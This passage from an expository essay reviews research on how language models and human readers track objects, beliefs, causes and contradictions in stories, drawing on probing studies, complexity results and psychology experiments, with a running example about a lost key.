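A model could answer correctly about Box 1 in two ways. It might update its record of every box as it reads each row of the table, or it might do nothing with the operations until the question comes and then collect whatever the text contains about Box 1. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which method models use in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

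Most of their experiments used CodeLlama-13B. They gave it texts that ended with words like "Box 1 contains the" and trained probes on its activations at that last "the". A "global" probe had to identify which box, if any, held a particular object. A "local" probe only had to tell whether the object was in the box named at the end of the text. If the model had kept an up-to-date record of every box as it read, both kinds of probe should have worked. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3, where guessing would give about 0.12. The local probes' accuracy was near 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. Other probes could tell whether an object had been mentioned at all. At the point of answering, then, the activations held a list of the mentioned objects and fairly accurate information about what was in Box 1, but no usable record of what was in all seven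 boxes.

Tang and colleagues also probed for the table of box contents at the box number in each operation, where a model making running updates would have just updated that box. Only 13% of the objects that these probes predicted to be in a box were really there. The model might instead have worked through the changes one after another in successive layers once it reached the question. The older contents of Box 1 would then have become readable in earlier layers than the current contents, but both became readable at around the same depth. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel when it reaches the question.

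These findings call for some caution. The local probes' 0.9 makes them look better than they are, since 43% of the objects they placed in the box were not there. The prompts contained no instructions or worked examples, and under those conditions CodeLlama-13B named the full contents of a changed box less than 30% of the time. A model that mostly fails at a task is poor evidence of how models succeed at it. Tang and colleagues partly meet this objection, because they tested successive layers only on texts where the model had answered correctly, and they found the same pattern in the more capable Llama-3.1-70B. But that model did much better when its prompt included two worked examples. Its accuracy then ranged from 91% after one change to 57% after seven, compared with between 26% and 56% without the examples. We can't tell from these results what its activations would have shown under the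 better prompt.

A different kind of training produces a different method. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the final order of a few objects after a series of shuffles. Their models combined neighbouring shuffles into one, then combined the results, covering twice as many steps with each layer:

(a₁ a₂)(a₃ a₄) → (a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄)

This does combine changes across layers, but it isn't a running update either, because the model never has to hold the order after each step. Tang and colleagues suspect that the box task doesn't require models to combine changes this way because each operation names the object it affects. A story can also name the object, as in "Tomas dropped the key." But if Ines and Tomas swap coats in the dark, and Tomas then swaps with a stranger, the letter in Ines's pocket moves without being mentioned, and the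 reader has to follow the coats to know who has it.

### The tag that removes an object everywhere

Adding an object turned out to work much like binding. When the model reaches the question, some of its attention heads (the separate units within a layer that perform attention) pass along the position of the right object in the text, and others use that position to retrieve its name. Removing an object is harder to study because success means that the model doesn't produce a particular word.

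Tang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked an object's name with and without a sentence that removed the object. Removing the jar from Box 2 made "jar" a less likely answer about Box 2, relative to the other objects, but so did removing it from a different box. Probes found what the researchers call a "remove tag" at two places in the sentence, the object's name and the box's number. Erasing the tag at the name made the model list the object again, while erasing it at the box number made no difference. The tag that affects the answer therefore records that the jar was removed, but not which box it was removed from.

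This is harmless in the original task because there is only ever one jar. The researchers worked out three situations where it should cause mistakes, wrote 300 texts for each, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
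| Two boxes hold objects with the same name | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An object comes back | Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the top two rows. It worked less well for the returning peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

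The hat is the least worrying case for fiction, because its instruction makes no sense as written and a person might reasonably assume that the writer meant Box 3. The other two cases have counterparts in novels. A plot may depend on two identical letters, one of which burns, and lost things often come back, as Ines's key would if she found it in the mud. By 2024, the larger model almost never failed on a returning object, which is the most relevant case for the Ines story, but it still lost track of one of two identical objects about a quarter of the time.

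The full analysis covers CodeLlama-13B and, for some parts, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that the researchers checked also suppressed objects removed from the wrong box. Today's frontier models are more capable and often write out their reasoning before they answer. Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of the closed ones for a remove tag, but the tests in the table need only text, so anyone can run them on any model.

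### How many changes a model can follow in one pass

Some researchers argue that the difficulty lies in the models' design. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of attention layers however long the story is. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) describe a text that consists of swaps, such as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5", followed by a question about where ball 5 ends up. With five or more balls, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly for texts of every length, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. Roughly, the conjecture means that some problems with a short sequential solution can't be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps. Merrill et al. prove the same limit for several state-space models, a rival design that many had expected to keep a running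 state.

Merrill and colleagues count tracking entities in a long narrative among the problems that this limit affects. But the limit concerns texts of unbounded length, and novels end. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, give a figure for the depth that a particular text needs. If each layer can join only steps that directly depend on each other, a chain of n dependent changes requires at least

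L = ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉

layers, because each layer can double the length of chain that the model has pieced together. A chain of 15 needs four layers. In their own experiment with chains of that length, small transformers needed four or five layers for full accuracy, and a single layer got about half the answers right.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that 32 layers suffice for a broad class of tracking problems on sequences of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on sequences of up to about 440,000. The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training won't necessarily find them. In their experiments, however, the depth that models needed closely matched the theory.

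By this measure, an ordinary plot needs few layers. If Ines recovers her key, it has changed places three times, which requires two layers. An heirloom that passes through a hundred hands requires seven. Many changes in a story don't form a chain, because the sentence states the outcome directly. Once Tomas drops the key in the river, its earlier holders don't affect where it is. A shell game could defeat a model that has to answer at once, but the limit on depth is a poor explanation for a model putting a key in the wrong character's hand.

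Written reasoning eases the limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how much the model writes before it answers. Writing a number of tokens that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, but a number that grows in proportion to the input lets a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state from a fixed list of possibilities. Such a machine can solve the ball problem. If the model writes "ball 5 is now in place 3", the next pass can start from there and has only one swap to work out. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), describes storing the machine's state in the generated tokens as the usual strategy in the proofs.

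In the box experiments with CodeLlama-13B, the tag at the box number became harder for the probes to read as the number of operations increased. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps because the model then relies on its tags only over short stretches. Notes on where everything is, whether written by a novelist or a model, would serve the same purpose.

### What Ines knows

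A story also has to keep track of what its characters believe. In effect, a reader needs one table for the world and another for each character, and a character's table changes only when that character learns of something. If B is what a character believes and e is the next event, then

B after e = B updated with e, if the character learns of e; otherwise B stays as it was.

When Tomas drops the key, the writer has to update the table of his beliefs but leave Ines's wrong until somebody tells her or she finds the key. Tomas also has beliefs about her beliefs. He can keep his secret only because he knows she still thinks he has the key.

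In linguistics, an "information state" is the set of situations that fit everything a listener has heard so far. A claim counts as true if it holds in all of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. After chapter 7, readers can rule out every situation in which Tomas still has the key. Ines's information state contains only those situations, so it excludes the real one. Li, Nye and Andreas used information states to design the probes in their 2021 study, but the probes looked for the state of the world as the text described it, not for what a mistaken character would believe.

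*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, a 2025 paper by Prakash and colleagues that Tang and colleagues build on, studies how a model tracks characters' beliefs. It uses very short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other has done. According to the paper, the model links each character with an object and its state, using a marker of their order in the text. When asked what a character believes, the model looks back to those links to find the answer. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model also links the two characters and uses that link to update the observer's beliefs. So here too the model seems to store pointers as it reads and work out much of the answer when a question comes.

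Those stories spell out who can see whom. A novel usually leaves readers to infer this from who was in the room, and its characters also learn things from letters, gossip and lies. The remove tag may also cause problems with belief. If it marks the key as gone everywhere, it would help a model answer "Where is the key?" but hinder it on "Where does Ines think it is?" Tang and colleagues didn't test this. Their two-pill case shows that a model can confuse the states of two things that share a name, and to handle a false belief it must track both the actual state of a thing and the state a character believes it is in.

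### Does coherence require running updates?

One simple argument from these findings is that language models can't write coherent stories, because doing so requires updating the state of every character and object as the story proceeds, and language models don't make such updates.

A writer doesn't need to keep every fact about a story's characters and objects current. The story needs the right fact at the point where it matters, and it makes no difference to the reader whether the writer remembered it all along or had just looked it up. People don't seem to keep everything current either, if Zwaan and Radvansky are right that most of a story stays in long-term memory until something prompts its recall. Updating facts as the story progresses would still be useful, because it makes any fact quick to retrieve and avoids leaving all the work until the fact is needed.

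The premise about models has reasonable support for a few open models that answer without writing anything down, but it doesn't hold for models in general. Models with suitable training do combine changes across their layers, and a model that writes "key: in the river" in its reasoning has updated the key's location in writing. Even if both premises were true of some model, they would show only that it lacked one way to stay coherent. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lacked a readable map of the boxes but still named the exact contents of many of them.

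A weaker argument still holds, which is that a model can gather facts on demand only if something prompts it to look for them. In the box task, the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the" tells the model exactly what to look for. In chapter 20, nothing in "Ines opened the box with the" prompts the model to recall the river. A researcher could separate failures to track a fact from failures to use it by stopping a model just before that sentence and asking where the key is. If the model answers correctly but still puts the key in Ines's hand when it continues the story, it could retrieve the key's location and failed to use it.

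## Causes, goals and which events matter

A reader of chapter 20 who asks how Ines got her key back has a reason to think of the river. Readers who ask about causes can look for particular earlier events, however distant, and ignore most of the rest of the book. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Trabasso and several colleagues used this idea to develop causal network analysis, a method for mapping stories. An analyst divides a story into events and draws a link wherever one event directly caused another. Researchers then use the resulting causal network to predict which events people will remember and consider important.

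### When one event causes another

Trabasso published the method in 1985, in one paper with Sperry and another with van den Broek. The analyst uses a counterfactual test to decide on each link. As Fletcher and Bloom (1988) define it in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, A causes B if B would not have happened without A in the circumstances the text describes. Causes can be physical, but they can also be motives or enabling conditions. Tomas couldn't have dropped the key if Ines had not given it to him, so giving it to him is a cause of the loss, even though it didn't make him drop it.

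The test separates causes from events that merely come first. Suppose the novel includes the lines "Tomas dropped the key in the river. The church clock struck nine." The clock would have struck even if Tomas had kept the key, so the first event didn't cause the second. The test also separates causes from things that merely occur together. In a drought the river runs low and the roads turn dusty, so a reader who learns of one will expect the other. But sweeping the roads wouldn't raise the river, because the lack of rain causes both the dust and the low water.

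Coincidence is harder to represent. Ines finds her key because she happens to cross the river in the few weeks when the mud is bare. She wouldn't have found it if either the drought or the crossing hadn't happened, so the test counts both as causes. The diagram doesn't show that they coincided by luck, though many readers would think less of the plot because of that luck.

The test fails when an event has two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose Ines leaves the village because the bakery where she works has closed and because she has found out about Tomas's silence. If only one of these had happened, she would still have left, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the usual repair in philosophy, which is to test each cause while imagining the other away. If the bakery had stayed open, her leaving would have depended on what she learned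 about Tomas, so that discovery counts as a cause. The closure counts by the same reasoning.

The repair needs limits, though. Suppose a friend stood ready to talk Ines into leaving but never had to. If we imagine away Ines's own reasons, her departure would depend on the friend, who did nothing. Characters in novels often have two good reasons for what they do, so analysts can't treat this as a rare exception.

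### A network for Ines's story

The table below uses the version of the novel in which a drought exposes the key, with one new event, Tomas's failed search.

| | Event | Direct causes | Direct effects | Links | On the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines locks her father's letter in a tin box | None | 2, 8 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Ines gives Tomas the only key | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Tomas drops the key in the river | 2 | 4, 5, 7 | 4 | Yes |
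| 4 | Tomas hides the loss from Ines | 3 | None | 1 | No |
| 5 | Tomas searches the river bed and finds nothing | 3 | None | 1 | No |
| 6 | A drought lowers the river | None | 7 | 1 | No |
| 7 | Ines finds the key in the mud | 3, 6 | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | Ines opens the box with the key | 1, 7 | None | 2 | Yes |

The causal chain consists of the events on a path of links from the story's opening to its outcome, here events 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. Events 4 and 5 are dead ends, since nothing follows from them. The drought is also off the chain because no earlier event leads to it, even though the outcome depends on it.

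Removing events 6 and 7 restores the continuity error. Event 8 then has a link only from event 1, so the chain shrinks to the first and last events, and the events about the key in between become dead ends. The diagram alone doesn't show the gap, so someone has to work out what opening a locked box requires and notice that the story no longer includes it.

The causal links also depend on judgement. One could argue that event 4 causes event 8, because if Tomas had confessed, Ines might have forced the box open long before the drought. Counting that link would put his secret on the chain. The secret would also be on the chain if the story ended with Ines leaving Tomas because of his silence, since it would then lead directly to the outcome.

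An event can also be on the chain without being necessary for the outcome. Each step from 1 to 8 passes the counterfactual test, but the test can fail for two events further apart. Tomas dropping the key is part of how Ines came to open the box in this story, but if he had never dropped it, she could have asked him for it and read her letter sooner.

### What people remember and put in summaries

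Fletcher and Bloom tested how well causal position predicts memory. Each of 48 students read eight simple ten-sentence stories and wrote down what they remembered of four of them. In one story, a farmer wants his dog to bark to frighten a stubborn donkey into the barn, but the dog refuses. The farmer then asks the cat to scratch the dog, and she also refuses until he drops a stone on her tail.

The researchers scored recall for each proposition. Whether a proposition belonged to an event on the chain accounted for 24% of the variation in recall, and the event's number of links accounted for 22%. The number of other propositions that mentioned the same people or things accounted for only 2%. The two causal measures overlap heavily, and all three measures together accounted for only 27% of the variation, even though the researchers had built the stories around goals and attempts to reach them.

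Trabasso and Sperry had already found that people judge events with more causal links to be more important. A rival theory holds that an event's importance depends on its place in a hierarchy of goals, with the main goal at the top and the steps towards it below. Van den Broek and Trabasso (1986), in *Causal networks versus goal hierarchies in summarizing text*, moved goals up and down that hierarchy in different versions of a story. Demoting a goal made people less likely to include it in a summary only if its causal role changed too. Statements were more likely to appear in summaries if they had more causal links or were on the causal chain.

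These findings predict that a summary of the Ines novel would keep the loss of the key, which has four links, and drop Tomas's failed search, which has one. They also predict that it would drop his secret. That seems wrong, because a reader who has just finished chapter 7 is thinking about what the secret will lead to, and a count of links covers only what an event has led to so far.

Readers can't compare each new event with everything before it, so a theory of causal reading also has to say which events they keep in mind. Fletcher and Bloom assumed that a proposition becomes easier to recall the more sentences it stays in short-term memory for. If p is the chance of recalling it after one sentence, then after k sentences

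P(recall) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.2, staying in mind for three sentences raises the chance from 20% to about 49%. They compared three accounts of what readers keep in mind from one sentence to the next.

| What the reader keeps in mind | Causal links the reader could detect | Variation in recall explained |
|---|---|---|
| The main topic and recent statements that share its people or things | 43% | 21% |
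| The latest event on the causal chain | 61% | 31% |
| The latest event on the chain, plus the current goal | 70% | 27% |

A reader using the first strategy would miss the link between the farmer asking the cat for help and the cat refusing. The third strategy would catch the most links, but the second was the best match for what the students remembered. Fletcher and Bloom were surprised that readers didn't seem to keep the goal in mind, and suggested that doing so takes up too much memory. They suspected that readers recall the goal when the story stops making sense locally.

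Readers connect events that are some distance apart in a story. In the three experiments in *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts* (1993), people recognised a statement from a story faster just after seeing a causally related one than after seeing an unrelated one. This held even when the two statements weren't next to each other in the story, so people don't remember a story simply as a chain in which each event leads to the next. But the texts were short, so even the separated statements were much closer together than events in chapters 7 and 20 of a novel.

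### Goals that stay open

A goal can cause events across a very long stretch of a story. Ines's wish to read her father's letter could explain something she does in any chapter until she reads it. *When all children comprehend*, a paper on research into children's understanding of stories, defines a goal as a desire that motivates later actions and an attempt as an action taken to achieve it. The attempt can succeed or fail, and the character may then pursue the goal again or abandon it. A character abandoning a goal is different from the author forgetting about it.

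Suh and Trabasso argued in 1993 that readers keep using a character's goal to explain events until the character achieves it. In a companion study, Trabasso and Suh had people talk aloud as they read. The readers connected events to distant causes at the points where an analysis of the story predicted they would. Their comments also predicted how readily people recognised a character's main goal and how coherent they found the stories.

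Other experiments interrupt readers with a test word to see what they are thinking about. In *Accessibility of Information About Goals During the Processing of Narrative Texts*, a character begins an investigation to catch a thief and later has the purser brought to his office. After reading about the purser, people had better access to the word "thief" than in a comparison version. *Narrative Comprehension and Aging* found that a character's unachieved goals were the most accessible to readers, followed by completed goals and then neutral information. Younger and older adults did not reliably differ. Asiala, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *The Role Of Goals And Goal Barriers In Predicting The Outcomes*, also found unachieved goals more accessible than completed ones, whether or not the character faced an obstacle.

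These results could mean that readers hold an unmet goal in mind the whole time, or that they let it go and recover it when something reminds them. *Resonance, contextual overlap and goal reactivation* (Jovet, Légal and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments by Albrecht and Myers that favour the second explanation. In the stories they used, a character left a goal unfinished and, after several sentences on another subject, acted as if it were complete. Readers slowed down there only if the text had just repeated a detail from the original scene, such as a leather chair. Repeating "leather chair" also reminded readers of the goal faster than repeating only "chair".

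Jovet and colleagues then asked whether the detail's place in the causal structure matters. In their stories, a character takes three steps towards a goal. Nicolas, for example, has ten pages to write up, so he opens a blue file, underlines the main ideas and takes index cards from a locker. Later the text mentioned either the file or the cards again. The 44 students took about 4.0 seconds to read the next sentence after a reminder of the last step, and 3.6 seconds after a reminder of the first. But they were not reliably slower when Nicolas had left the work unfinished, so the experiment is weak evidence that the reminder brought the unmet goal back to mind.

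If goals do depend on reminders, a novelist can't assume that readers still have Ines's letter in mind after ten chapters about something else. A glimpse of the tin box under her bed might be enough to remind them of it.

### Can a language model tell cause from order?

A model can correctly answer a question about a story's causes without working them out. Most stories tell causes before effects, so a model could treat whatever came earlier as the cause. Most stories also follow real-world rules, so it could answer from general knowledge.

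Both shortcuts are easy to test for. The novel could remove the help from order by opening with Ines finding the key and explaining only in a flashback how it got into the mud. It could remove the help from general knowledge by giving her village a miller upstream who shuts his sluice whenever it rains, so that heavy rain lowers the river. A model that still answers that a drought exposed the key isn't using the story. The older models that de Langis and colleagues tested had trouble with causal inferences from verb aspect, which suggests a similar weakness because those inferences depend on the story's exact wording.

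In novels, the cause can also be hard to find. Ou and Lapata (2026), in *Storyline Trees*, point out that causal links can stretch over hundreds of pages with no wording to mark them. They had a model divide each novel into scenes, summarise every scene and arrange the summaries under storylines and broader themes. When answering a question, the model could look at this outline, pick a storyline and retrieve more scenes related to it, for up to ten rounds. On three sets of questions about novels, this worked better than giving the model as much of the book as would fit or using a model with extra training on long texts.

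The outline helped models find evidence, but it is not a causal network. One of the two ways of building it groups scenes by similarity of meaning, and in both the model retrieves scenes by their similarity to a storyline's title. The counterfactual test was meant to exclude this kind of association. Retrieving scenes with the title "The father's letter" would probably find those with the tin box, but might well miss a drought. The better answers therefore don't show that the models had traced causes.

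### Where models look when they summarise a novel

If people's summaries reflect causal importance, a model's summaries may reveal which events it treats as important. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright novels with summaries by nine models. The novels averaged 32 chapters and about 147,000 tokens. Each model summarised every novel four times, with and without the full text and with and without Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries, for a total of 5,400 summaries.

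Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, then matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters whose events it described, processing one chapter at a time. The researchers used these matches to calculate how each summary's coverage was spread over the novel. In the table, a position of 0 is the start of the novel and 1 is the end. Skew measures how lopsided the spread is, and negative values mean that it leans towards the second half. The rows for single models average all four kinds of prompt, while the last two rows average all nine models without Wikipedia's advice.

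| Summaries by | Average position | Skew | Chapters left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's writers | 0.54 | −0.06 | 22% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.57 | −0.19 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | −0.19 | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.54 | −0.10 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.12 | 35% |
| All models, given the full text | 0.57 | −0.18 | 27% |
| All models, given only title and author | 0.53 | −0.02 | 42% |

Most models emphasize the end of a book more than Wikipedia's writers do, but the difference in average position is small. A difference of 0.03 is about one chapter in a novel of 32. The average somewhat understates the pattern because much of the extra attention is concentrated in the final stretch. GPT 5.4's coverage spikes visibly there, while Wikipedia's writers cover the whole book fairly evenly. GPT 5.4 also leaves out fewer chapters than the human writers do, so its emphasis on the ending doesn't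 come from skipping the middle.

Prompts without the text show how much the models rely on memory, since these famous novels were probably in their training data. Given only the title and author, the models wrote summaries in which 23% of sentences matched no chapter, compared with 5% when they had the text. The summaries from memory also followed the order of the chapters less closely, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 means exactly in order, compared with 0.62 for those written with the text and 0.70 for Wikipedia's. So the models do use the text when they have it. The lean towards endings appears when they have the text, so it is unlikely to come simply from remembering how famous books end. These results don't test causal reasoning, because a summary can follow the chapters in perfect order without connecting any of them.

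Hicke and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how models distribute attention over a long text, since earlier research found that models neglect material in the middle. They measured Qwen 3.5 9B's attention to each chapter while it summarised four novels. For 63% of summary sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. The figure was 86% or 95% for the short novel *Carmilla*, depending on the prompt, but only 25% or 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters.

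This is some evidence that the model has trouble aiming its attention in longer books, but it doesn't explain the lean towards endings. The researchers measured only whether attention went to the chapter being summarised, and attention that missed it could have fallen earlier or later in the book. They also chose a model whose average position is the same as Wikipedia's. The lean also grows with model size, even though the largest models otherwise resemble the human writers most closely. The prompt's layout may be a simpler explanation, since the instruction to summarise came straight after the novel's last page. Moving the instruction to the top would test that.

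Errors in matching sentences to chapters could also distort the comparison. GPT-OSS scored 80 out of 100 against the judgement of two human experts on four novels, using a measure that penalises both wrong and missed matches. Random errors would only blur the difference between people and models, but errors that affect one kind of summary more than the other could create a difference. The experts checked only Wikipedia summaries, and the models write differently. Each of GPT 5.4's sentences matches 2.7 chapters on average, compared with 1.9 or 2.0 for Wikipedia's. If GPT-OSS tends to match such broad sentences to late chapters, that could explain part of the gap, which is small. Having people match a sample of GPT 5.4's summaries by hand would show whether this happens.

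Even with perfect matching, Wikipedia is only one standard of importance. Several volunteers write each plot summary, and they may go through a book chapter by chapter and so cover it more evenly than a reader telling a friend about it would. The psychologists' standard could support the models' emphasis on endings. A story's outcome is on the causal chain by definition, and several chains often meet in late chapters, as the river, the drought and the letter do in the last two events of Ines's story. Early events could also rank high by this standard, because they have had the longest time to produce effects. To find out whether the models overrate endings, researchers could build causal networks for some of the 150 novels and count how many events on the chain each summary includes.

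## Noticing that a story contradicts itself

A reader who knows that the key is in the river will notice the error in chapter 20 only if they compare the two scenes. Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s over how much readers compare scenes without being asked to.

### What readers infer unprompted

McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), in *Inference During Reading*, proposed the minimalist hypothesis that readers automatically make only those inferences that rest on easily available information or that they need to connect neighbouring sentences.

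On McKoon and Ratcliff's account, people read less superficially when they have a particular purpose, as an editor does, and build further inferences on top of the automatic ones. This gave minimalists a good answer to much of the evidence against them, because many experiments that found richer inferences had given people tasks that encouraged extra effort.

Graesser, Singer and Trabasso proposed a rival theory, constructionism, in which readers also try for global coherence. Steiner (2011) describes this in *Individual differences in updating information during reading* as an active search of memory for characters' motives and the causes of events. When Trabasso and Suh asked people to talk aloud, they did connect events to distant causes. But a minimalist could object that talking aloud is a special task, since people who have to comment on a story will look for something to comment on.

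The same three psychologists criticised minimalism directly in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading* (1994). Another critique, *Minimalism versus constructionism*, called the choice between the two theories false, because readers often need the processes that constructionists describe just to fit neighbouring sentences together. For example, readers have to picture a flood to connect a river that rose all night with a family eating breakfast on the roof. The critique also called minimalism hedged and hard to test. Much of the hedging is in the words "easily available". If a fact from many pages back affects someone's reading, a minimalist can reply that it must have been easily available.

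### Mary orders a cheeseburger

In 1993 Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien tested whether readers check a sentence against earlier parts of a story even when it fits well with the sentences just before it. Their method, the contradiction paradigm, compares versions of a story that differ only in whether a later sentence conflicts with something earlier.

In the best-known story, which Steiner reprints, Mary arrives early at a restaurant to meet her friend Joan. The next four sentences describe her habits. In one version she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and refuses anything fried, and in another she eats at McDonald's at least three times a week. In the six sentences after that, Joan arrives and the two chat and study the menu. Every version then continues with the same sentence, "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries."

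Readers took longer to read that sentence when Mary was a vegetarian. The sentence follows naturally from the menu and the waiter, so a local coherence problem can't explain the delay.

Stewart, Kidd and Haigh (2009), in *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies*, showed people stories one word at a time to find out when a contradiction starts to slow reading. In one story, a singer named Carly stands at either the side or the centre of the stage. Four sentences later she "moved to the centre of the stage", which conflicts with the version where she is already there. Readers slowed down on the conflicting words themselves. Guzman and Klin had earlier found a reliable delay only on the line after the conflict, but they timed whole lines, which could hide a small effect. Stewart and his colleagues asked occasional comprehension questions, none about the conflicting details, so readers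 had little reason to look for errors.

These results count against any theory on which readers automatically check only the last sentence or two. They are less of a problem for minimalism as McKoon and Ratcliff stated it. The story dwells on Mary's diet for four sentences and returns to the subject half a page later, so her vegetarianism may well have been easily available. These experiments don't cover the much harder case of a fact that a novelist mentions once, three hundred pages before contradicting it.

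### Facts that are no longer true

In 1998 O'Brien and his colleagues added a version in which Mary was never a vegetarian at all.

| What the reader learns about Mary | Time taken to read that she ordered a cheeseburger |
|---|---|
| She eats at McDonald's at least three times a week | Shortest |
| Joan once told people at a party, as a joke, that Mary was a strict vegetarian | In between |
| She has been a strict vegetarian for ten years | Longest |

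Joan's joke slows readers down, which it shouldn't do if they actively keep their picture of Mary up to date. O'Brien explains the delay by a process he calls resonance, in which each new phrase sends a signal through all of memory and brings back whatever has enough in common with it, whether or not it is true. Reading about the cheeseburger therefore brings back everything about Mary's eating, including the joke. In a later experiment, a woman stops her husband from cutting down an oak, but then lightning strikes the tree and it has to come down anyway. Readers still slowed down when they read that only a stump remained.

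Zwaan and Madden disputed this interpretation in 2004, arguing that the stories had confounds. When they removed these, their results supported a "here-and-now" account, in which readers work from the current state of affairs. Other studies found ways to stop an old fact from interfering. In one that Steiner describes, a character who used to fear heights takes up skydiving, and readers had no trouble with this if the story had spent several sentences on her new love of high places. Rapp and Kendeou found that a single sentence could be enough if it explained why the old information was wrong. In Steiner's own experiments, such explanations helped skilled readers, but less skilled readers still slowed down.

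This gives a novelist a practical reason to prefer the fuller repair of the Ines story. "By autumn the key was back in Ines's drawer" only replaces the old fact. The sentence about the drought explains why that fact no longer holds, so readers should be less troubled by the river when Ines opens the box.

### Contradictions that people miss

Readers can also miss glaring errors. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Neither ignorance nor simple forgetting explains this "Moses illusion". Buttner (2002) lists experiments in which studying the relevant facts beforehand helped people answer questions faster and more accurately, but made no clear difference to how well they detected distorted questions.

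O'Brien and Anne Cook later divided the process into three automatic steps, described in *Knowledge revision processes during reading*. New words activate related information in memory, the reader integrates the two, and the reader then validates the result by checking whether it is consistent. The Moses question brings the story of the ark to mind, but it seems to pass the final check because Moses resembles Noah closely enough. A reader of chapter 20 could miss the contradiction in the same way, because Ines once had the key and it seems natural for her to open her own box with it. Or the reader might not recall the river at all, which would be a failure of activation.

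In 1982, Arthur Glenberg, who later ran the sweatshirt experiment, and two colleagues asked people to look for contradictions in short texts. Readers often missed them and still rated their own understanding as high. The researchers called this the "illusion of knowing".

These failures are compatible with the delays in the Mary story. Reading times are averaged over many people and stories, so the average can rise even if many readers notice nothing. Someone may also hesitate over a sentence without being able to say what is wrong with it. Measuring whether people recognise a contradiction requires a different task, such as the one in *Validation of illustrated texts*, where readers judged after every sentence whether it was consistent with the story so far.

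### Language models read about Mary

In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave stories of this kind to six open models. Of the 25 pairs they used, 18 came from psychologists' experiments, and they wrote the other seven with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists. For each model, they measured how predictable the conflicting sentence was, examined its activations, and had it rate the story's coherence.

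They measured predictability as perplexity, which they calculated from the probability that the model gave to each token in the sentence:

perplexity = (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ))^(−1/n)

Each probability depends on everything earlier in the story. A perplexity of 12 means the sentence was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens. All six models gave the sentence a higher average perplexity in the version where it caused a conflict, which is the closest equivalent to a reader slowing down. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average in the psychologists' stories about character traits rose from 6.3 to 11.7.

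The researchers then trained probes to distinguish the two versions using activations from the end of the conflicting sentence and from the end of the story. Finally, they asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the conflict | Probe accuracy at the story's end | Average rating, coherent version | Average rating, incoherent version |
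|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, with reasoning | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |

The probes detected the conflict well, but most of the models rated the broken stories nearly as highly as the intact ones. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest gap between the two ratings. The paper gives this gap as 1.66 points, although its printed averages differ by 1.86. Asking the models for a true or false verdict on whether the story was coherent didn't help.

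The models may have lost track of the conflict as the story went on, since the probes did worse at the end. De Langis and colleagues also consider that the information may have stayed at the conflicting sentence, where attention could still reach it, without being copied forward. That would match the box experiments, in which CodeLlama seemed to gather facts only when it reached a question. But the rating prompt asked about coherence, so even in that case the models made poor use of the information available to them.

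The probes may also have detected unexpectedness rather than incoherence. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is unexpected, but so is a good plot twist that fits the story. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate unexpectedness from incoherence with their stories. The comparison with the ratings is also uneven, because the probes were trained on labelled examples and applied only at the relevant sentence, while the models had to find the problem themselves.

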